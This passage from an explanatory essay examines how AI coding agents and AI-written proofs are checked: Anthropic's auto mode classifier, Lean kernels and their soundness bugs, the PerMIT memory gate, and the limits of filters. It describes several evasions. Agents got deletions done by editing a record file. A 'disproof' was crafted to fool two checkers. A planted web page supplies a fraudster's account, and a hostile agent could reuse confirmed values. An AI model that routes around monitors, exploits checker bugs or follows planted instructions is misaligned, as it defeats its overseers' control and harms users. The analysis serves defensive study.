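*Ajar* also tested auto mode on AgentDojo's office tasks, where it allowed 30.1% of the unneeded calls, weighted by harm, nearly as many as the simple list of tools allowed. It refused only 1% to 3% of the optional steps that a task entitled the agent to take. Anthropic designed auto mode to stop destructive, irreversible and outward-facing actions, which is a less strict aim than holding an agent to the minimum it needs.

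### The rules that stay fixed

Some ordinary rules still apply alongside the classifier. A deny rule blocks matching commands in every mode, whatever the classifier would decide. When a session enters auto mode, the software sets aside any allow rule broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as permission to run any Python program, because it would let the agent bypass the classifier. If the classifier returns no verdict, the software blocks the action.

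Users can easily mistake an instruction for one of these rules. If a user types "don't push", the classifier will normally block attempts to upload code. But according to Anthropic's documentation, the software doesn't store the instruction as a rule. The classifier rereads it from the conversation at each check, so it can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space. The documentation recommends a deny rule for "a hard guarantee", but a deny rule compares the text of a command with a pattern, and in one optional mode the agent can run commands in forms that the patterns don't match.

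Anthropic's "hard denies", such as the ban on sending secrets to outside services, still depend on the classifier's judgement. Anthropic says the classifier is designed never to approve these actions, and the user can't override a hard deny by asking. But the classifier still has to recognise that a particular command would leak a secret.

### Counting before and after

Suppose the policy forbids deleting a colleague's files, and the owner still relies partly on the agent to behave. In every row, the permission software and the agent together form a failure set, so the table lists the software only where no other component makes the decision.

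| Proposed action | User approves each action | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Shell command that no rule covers | {agent, user} | {agent, classifier} |
| Edit inside the project folder | {agent, user} | {agent} |
| Command that a deny rule forbids | {agent, permission software} | {agent, permission software} |

For shell commands, trust has moved from the user to the classifier. The evidence favours this move for users who click through prompts, because the classifier caught many more of the dangerous commands in the only direct comparison and didn't get worse as the session went on. But Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of important systems. The move also gives one company control of both the agent and its checker. And since everyone's sessions use much the same classifier, a type of command that it misses for one user will probably get past it for others too,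 while the mistakes of inattentive users would vary somewhat from person to person.

Auto mode removes a check on edits inside the project folder without replacing it. Anthropic's reason is that programmers can review such edits later and undo them with version control. In tests by Ji and colleagues, 36.8% of the actions that changed anything were edits of this kind, so the classifier never checked them. When the usual command for deleting something wasn't available, agents often got the same result by editing the file that recorded it. Counting the exempt edits raised the overall miss rate from 70.3% to 81.0%.

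Auto mode also makes the wording of the request more important. A user who approves each command has a second chance to notice that the agent is about to delete a colleague's files, even if the request never ruled that out. In auto mode, the agent could follow the request, the classifier could correctly apply what it has read, and the files could still be deleted. {request} is then a failure set by itself, and the person who wrote the request may not realise it left anything out.

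## When a check can be simpler than what it checks

A coding agent's permission checker often has no written rule to apply, but a mathematical theorem is an exact statement, so mathematics can show how simple a checker can be when the specification is clear. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979 that no manageable number of additions and multiplications can compute certain polynomials. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that an internal Claude model discovered the proof, then wrote a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. OpenAI published its own proof the same day, as miho (2026) reports in *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*.

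### What Lean's kernel does

Lean expands each proof into an explicit expression in which every step uses a rule of logic or an earlier result. A program called the kernel then accepts the expression only if every step obeys the rules, no matter who wrote the proof. Similarly, it may take a while to discover that 8,051 isn't prime, but anyone who has the factors 83 and 97 can confirm it with one multiplication, wherever the factors came from.

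Lean's kernel is small compared with the proofs it checks. In *Trusted codebase size*, Dvořák (2025) asked how much code Lean's users have to trust. Floris van Doorn tentatively estimated about 20,000 lines for the kernel and 6,000 to 8,000 for the independently written checkers. The AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released on 20 November 2026 has 17 million lines, about 850 times as many as the kernel.

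Checking it was also quick. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the fastest checker took 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another took 28 minutes on 80. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct a day after the release, too soon for anyone to have read its 17 million lines.

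### What people still have to trust

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, so an AI model that could add its own axioms could prove anything. Anyone can use Lean to list the axioms a theorem depends on. Sutherland found that Alpöge's main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms.

The formal statement is harder to check, because the kernel can't tell whether it means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

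for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. Someone would probably notice the mistake, since the statement has no valid proof. A mistake that made the statement too easy to prove would be worse. If the author accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 2, no number would qualify, so the statement would be vacuously true and the kernel would accept a very short proof.

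Some theorems can be stated in one line with definitions from Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, which human experts have checked carefully. Others first need thousands of lines of new definitions.

| Theorem | Lean proof | New definitions the statement needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million lines | none |
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million lines | none |
| Classification of finite simple groups | complete | about 5,600 lines |
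| Hodge conjecture | none, statement only | over 10,000 lines |

Anthropic reports that, for Fermat's Last Theorem, people wrote only one line of Lean, the statement of the goal, and Claude wrote the rest in eleven days. An AI system also wrote the definitions for the classification of finite simple groups, and the Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

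People can also misunderstand which theorem the code proves. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed it. To rule out this mistake for the Riemann hypothesis, volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement of it, and two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

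Suppose a hostile AI has written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the policy is that nobody accepts a false proof. The failure sets are the formal statement alone, the axioms alone, both comparison tools together, and all the checkers together, along with any machine or software they share. The AI is in none of these sets, even though it wrote all 17 million lines of the proof.

### When the kernel was wrong

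A soundness bug lets a kernel accept a proof of a false statement. One such bug is enough to defeat the whole system, because any statement follows from a contradiction. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel could drop part of a certain kind of definition without checking it. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The developers pushed a fix an hour later.

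The disproof had also passed a week-old copy of nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language. Nanoda didn't have the kernel's bug but had an unrelated one, and the disproof was built so that both checkers would miss its error. As with AI monitors, two checkers that rarely fail together by accident can still fail together when somebody picks a case that both get wrong. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had copied that part of the kernel's design.

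In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), who works on proof assistants, doubts that second checkers are worth the trouble. Paulson knew of no case where one had caught an error that the main kernel missed. De Moura, Lean's creator, replies that the disproof needed two separate bugs, and that users should keep both checkers up to date. Nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug, so the current version would presumably have rejected the disproof. The release notes in the Lean Language Reference also describe some bugs that affect even the recommended way of checking a proof, unless people also run an outside checker. Running one seems worthwhile, though Paulson is right that there is little record of one catching errors.

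A bug outside the kernel can mislead people too. In Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), a fault in how Lean handles text makes it display a nonsensical proof of the theorem as checked. The fault affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, the version Alpöge's proof used. The Lean and Mathlib communities had reduced this kind of risk by exporting the proof to a file containing no runnable code and running several checkers on that file.

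AI models have made soundness bugs easier to find. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a researcher working with GPT-5.6 Sol found one that was fixed a few days before the Collatz incident. An AI model told to prove a hard theorem might therefore look for a bug instead, though Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen a model do this without being asked to. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard checked Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for such tricks, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. He had an AI agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, about 100 lines out of 13 million.

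### A checker with its own proof

By October 2026, Lean's developers had a checker, con-leche, with a proof that it is sound. De Moura (2026) says in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning a collection of sets in which all of it is true. A contradiction has no model, so con-leche can't accept one unless set theory is inconsistent.

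This is somewhat circular, because the official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. But a false theorem could get past con-leche this way only if con-leche had a bug and the official kernel accepted a faulty argument that the bug didn't exist. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes an earlier attempt to verify a checker, which exposed a soundness bug before the verification was complete.

Con-leche still depends on the compiler that turns it into machine code and on the software that runs it. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into another language, Rust, and to prove that the translation follows the same checking procedure. The two versions use different compilers, which are unlikely to share a bug.

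Paulson argues that the designers of systems like Lean put too much into the kernel. Breitner's work gives this some backing. While developing con-leche, he built a tool that can construct every kind of data definition Lean allows from five basic ones, so a kernel might need to support only those five. De Moura says a colleague is working on simpler kernels.

### Proof-carrying code

Computer scientists have used the same division of labour outside mathematics. George Necula's 1997 paper "Proof-Carrying Code" considers a computer that has to run a program from a stranger. The computer's owner first publishes a safety policy, such as "the program never writes outside its own memory". The stranger then sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy.

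The receiving computer uses the program and the policy to generate a logical formula that is true only if the program is safe, then checks that the proof establishes this formula. Because the computer generates the formula itself, the stranger can't get a program accepted by proving something easier. If someone alters the program in transit, either the proof fails the check or the altered program is still safe. The stranger does the hard work of finding the proof, and the owner trusts the policy, the formula generator and the proof checker.

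An AI model can take the stranger's place. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how one rewrote zlib, a widely used program for compressing data, in Lean and proved that

decompress(compress(data)) = data

for all data under a gigabyte, at every compression level. This is a very good specification for some purposes, because it is short and rules out any loss of data. But a program that left the data exactly as it was would also satisfy it, so the theorem doesn't show that the program makes files smaller.

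The same kind of gap explains two bugs discussed in bumbledraven's *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (2026). One let an attacker make the proved program unavailable, which no specification had ruled out. The other was in the C++ software that runs Lean programs, which the proof assumed worked correctly.

### Has verification become cheaper?

seL4's proof took years of work, which made this kind of assurance impractical for most software. In 2026, AI models made writing proofs far less work. Breitner began experimenting with a new way to check proofs on 30 July. He abandoned that version because it was too slow, but by 15 October, eleven weeks after he began, he had con-leche ready for Lean to ship. The effort to verify lean4lean by more traditional means had already taken several years.

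Ordinary software shows the same trend. In *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026), AI agents chose what to verify in three existing codebases, wrote the specifications and proved them. They produced over 1,200 theorems with almost no human labour and found bugs in a drone's autopilot. A larger project, *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), used Claude Opus 5.5 to work through CPython, the program that runs most Python code. By November the model had written 613,318 lines of Lean covering 4,071 functions, or about 16% of CPython. The project led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that ordinary Python code could use to crash CPython or corrupt its memory.

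Whereas seL4's proof covers the real code, Andrews and Zhang proved theorems about a copy of each function in Lean, after testing the copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs. If a copy behaves differently from the original on an untested input, a theorem can be true of the copy but false of the original. A second AI agent also has to approve each function, so the count of 4,071 partly depends on a model's judgement about whether the right things were proved.

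Deciding what to prove has not become easier to the same extent. Python has no precise written definition, so the project mostly had to infer what Python's functions are supposed to do from CPython's behaviour. An AI model can propose a specification quickly, but if nobody reads it, the owner is trusting the model to have specified the right thing.

### An agent's memory with proved limits

An AI agent can also run in a system with a proven guarantee that holds even if the agent is hostile. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system for agents that keep notes between sessions. These notes are risky because an attacker can plant something on a web page today that affects the agent weeks later.

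Suppose an agent reads a page that gives a new bank account number for the company's printing supplier and saves the number. PerMIT marks the number as untrusted because it didn't come from the user. When the agent recalls the number, it gets only a reference that it can pass on but can't read. If the agent passes the reference to the payment tool, a confirmation gate shows the user the exact number, where it came from and the original instruction. The payment goes ahead only after someone confirms the number.

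PerMIT's first theorem says that every value reaching a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or something the user confirmed, character for character, for that tool. The second concerns influence. Take two runs with the same starting state, the same user input and the same random choices, but different untrusted material in memory. Let D be the full record of what the gate displayed and what the user decided, and let B be everything the agent did. Then

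D(run 1) = D(run 2) ⟹ B(run 1) = B(run 2)

So untrusted notes can change the agent's behaviour only by changing something on the gate's record. Both theorems cover every strategy the agent could follow, including a malicious one, because the proofs depend only on the fixed set of operations through which the agent can reach the memory.

The theorems assume that the system labels every value by its true source, that nobody alters a note after the system stores it, and that the gate shows exactly what it is about to release. These assumptions concern ordinary software, which engineers can inspect. The first theorem also treats a confirmation as genuine permission, even if the person who gave it wasn't paying attention. A computer has checked the proofs in Lean, but only for one user's memory, not for the part that lets users share notes.

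For the policy "no payment to an account the user neither typed nor confirmed", the failure sets are {labelling software}, {note storage}, {gate} and whatever those run on. The policy "no payment to a fraudster" adds {whoever confirms}, which can be a person, a language model, or both. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, most testers approved a dangerous command. In Jiang and colleagues' tests on a benchmark of delayed attacks, no attack succeeded, even when lightweight models did the confirming. This is encouraging, but the tests only sample the models' behaviour, while the theorems cover every case.

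A confirmation also permits more than a user might expect, because it covers one value for one tool and doesn't limit the purpose, the date or the other details of the call. If a user has confirmed one supplier's account when paying a £50 bill, and the amount £4,200 when paying another supplier, a hostile agent could later send £4,200 to the first supplier and the theorem would still hold.

When users share notes, a note becomes available to others without further checks once enough users have confirmed it. Jiang and colleagues prove that the risk of accepting a poisoned note falls as the community grows, under assumptions about how accurately people check and how many false identities an attacker can create. A new user therefore trusts strangers' judgement and an estimate of how many of those strangers are false identities.

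### What a weaker filter cannot do

The filters that Anthropic and others use also need much less computation than the models they guard. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball and colleagues (2025) prove that for some language models, an attacker can easily produce harmful prompts that no filter with less computing power than the model can distinguish from harmless ones.

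"Cannot distinguish" here means that the probability that the filter blocks one of these harmful prompts is almost equal to the probability that it blocks a comparable harmless one. A filter that lets through 99% of the harmless prompts must therefore let through about 99% of the harmful ones. The paper also describes a natural setting in which filtering the model's answers is computationally intractable.

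The theorem about prompts assumes that some problems are quick to create but take a chosen amount of computation to solve, with no shortcut. Cryptographers widely believe this, though nobody has proved it. The theorem covers only filters that can't look inside the model, so it doesn't directly rule out probes.

The result shows that such models exist, but not that any particular commercial model is one of them or that real attackers would find the prompts. It doesn't cover a filter with as much computing power as the model, and it doesn't give an average error rate for ordinary use. A filter that blocked every prompt would stop all the harmful ones, but it would be useless.

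Ball and colleagues conclude that intelligence can't be separated from judgement. This seems too strong as a general claim, because the proof checker Lean separates them. Proving the Riemann hypothesis would take extraordinary intelligence, but a program of a few thousand lines could check a proof written in Lean.

Lean's checker can be simple because the author of a proof has to supply the whole proof, and a formal statement specifies exactly what it must establish. The checker could verify a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without being able to find one. A chatbot's filter receives no proof that a prompt is harmless, so it has to determine that itself, and it may be unable to if it has less computing power than the model. Asking the sender for a proof wouldn't help, because nobody has an exact definition of "harmless".

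### Could the same method make AI safe in the world?

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes applying this method to AI systems that act in the world. In their design, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate serves the same purpose as the proof in proof-carrying code, but it covers effects on the outside world instead of a computer's memory.

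Suppose an AI controls a hospital pump that delivers a drug. The rule "never more than 5 milligrams an hour" is easy to specify, and engineers could prove that the controlling software obeys it, given a model of the pump's motor. Proving that the software obeys "never harm the patient" would also require a model of the patient. If that model described the average patient, the proof could be valid and still allow a dose that is safe for nearly everyone but kills someone with an undiagnosed condition.

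Andrew Dickson made this kind of objection in a 2024 essay, "Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety". He argued that a proof applies to a mathematical model, and that for most of the dangers people worry about, nobody has a model accurate enough to support a strong guarantee or the measurements needed to set up such a model. Social harm is even harder to model, because two careful people can disagree about whether a message is manipulative even when they know all the facts.

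Supporters can reply that a guarantee doesn't have to be absolute. Dalrymple and colleagues allow guarantees that bound the probability of harm, as do Bensalem and colleagues in their more recent paper, and a cautious world model can include many possible patients. This helps where there are good statistics, as there are for machine parts. But for an AI system that may do things nobody has tried, the probabilities have to come from somebody's judgement, and trust moves to whoever supplied them.

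Claude's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026 has weakened a different objection, that a certificate for a complicated system would be too long and take too much labour to write. But more computing power won't produce a definition of harm that people agree on. The more promising approach is to specify something narrower that people can define, as PerMIT does with its memory. The owner then has to argue, without a proof, that keeping to the narrow rule prevents most of the harm.

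### Four conditions for trusting less

A check reduces what an owner must trust, rather than moving it, when four conditions hold in addition to James Anderson's requirements that nobody can bypass the check or tamper with it.

The owner needs a specification that people can read. If the only specification is 5,600 lines that an AI wrote and nobody has checked, the owner is trusting the AI again. A short specification isn't always enough, as the compression theorem shows, but the owner can at least see what it leaves out.

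Checking must also be simpler and take less effort than doing the work. If it required a second system as complicated as the first, the owner would have no better reason to trust the second. Usually the check takes little effort only because the producer does extra work to supply a certificate. Even then, the effort of checking can grow. De Moura reports one Lean project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and says that the current way of running outside checkers won't scale to projects of that size.

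A checker needs evidence that the guarded model can't falsify, such as a record the model can't edit or a certificate that passes only if the claim is true. The model can supply such a certificate itself. An AI may write every line of a Lean proof, but its honesty is irrelevant because it can't make an invalid proof valid. An agent's written justification for a payment isn't safe evidence, because it can be persuasive whether or not the payment is correct.

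Finally, the system must refuse whenever the check doesn't succeed. When Sutherland ran the versions of con-leche and its Rust translation that came with Lean, neither gave a verdict on the Riemann proof because they didn't support one kind of definition in it. Lean4lean ran out of its allowed steps on 5 of the 175,187 files. None of these results counted as acceptance. The proof passed after Sutherland used a newer version of con-leche and raised lean4lean's step limit.

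Refusing by default did the mathematicians very little harm, since a true theorem is still true after a delay and anyone can run the check again. It would harm the chemistry assistant's owner much more, because almost no honest question comes with a proof that the answer will be harmless, and an assistant that required such a proof would refuse nearly everyone.
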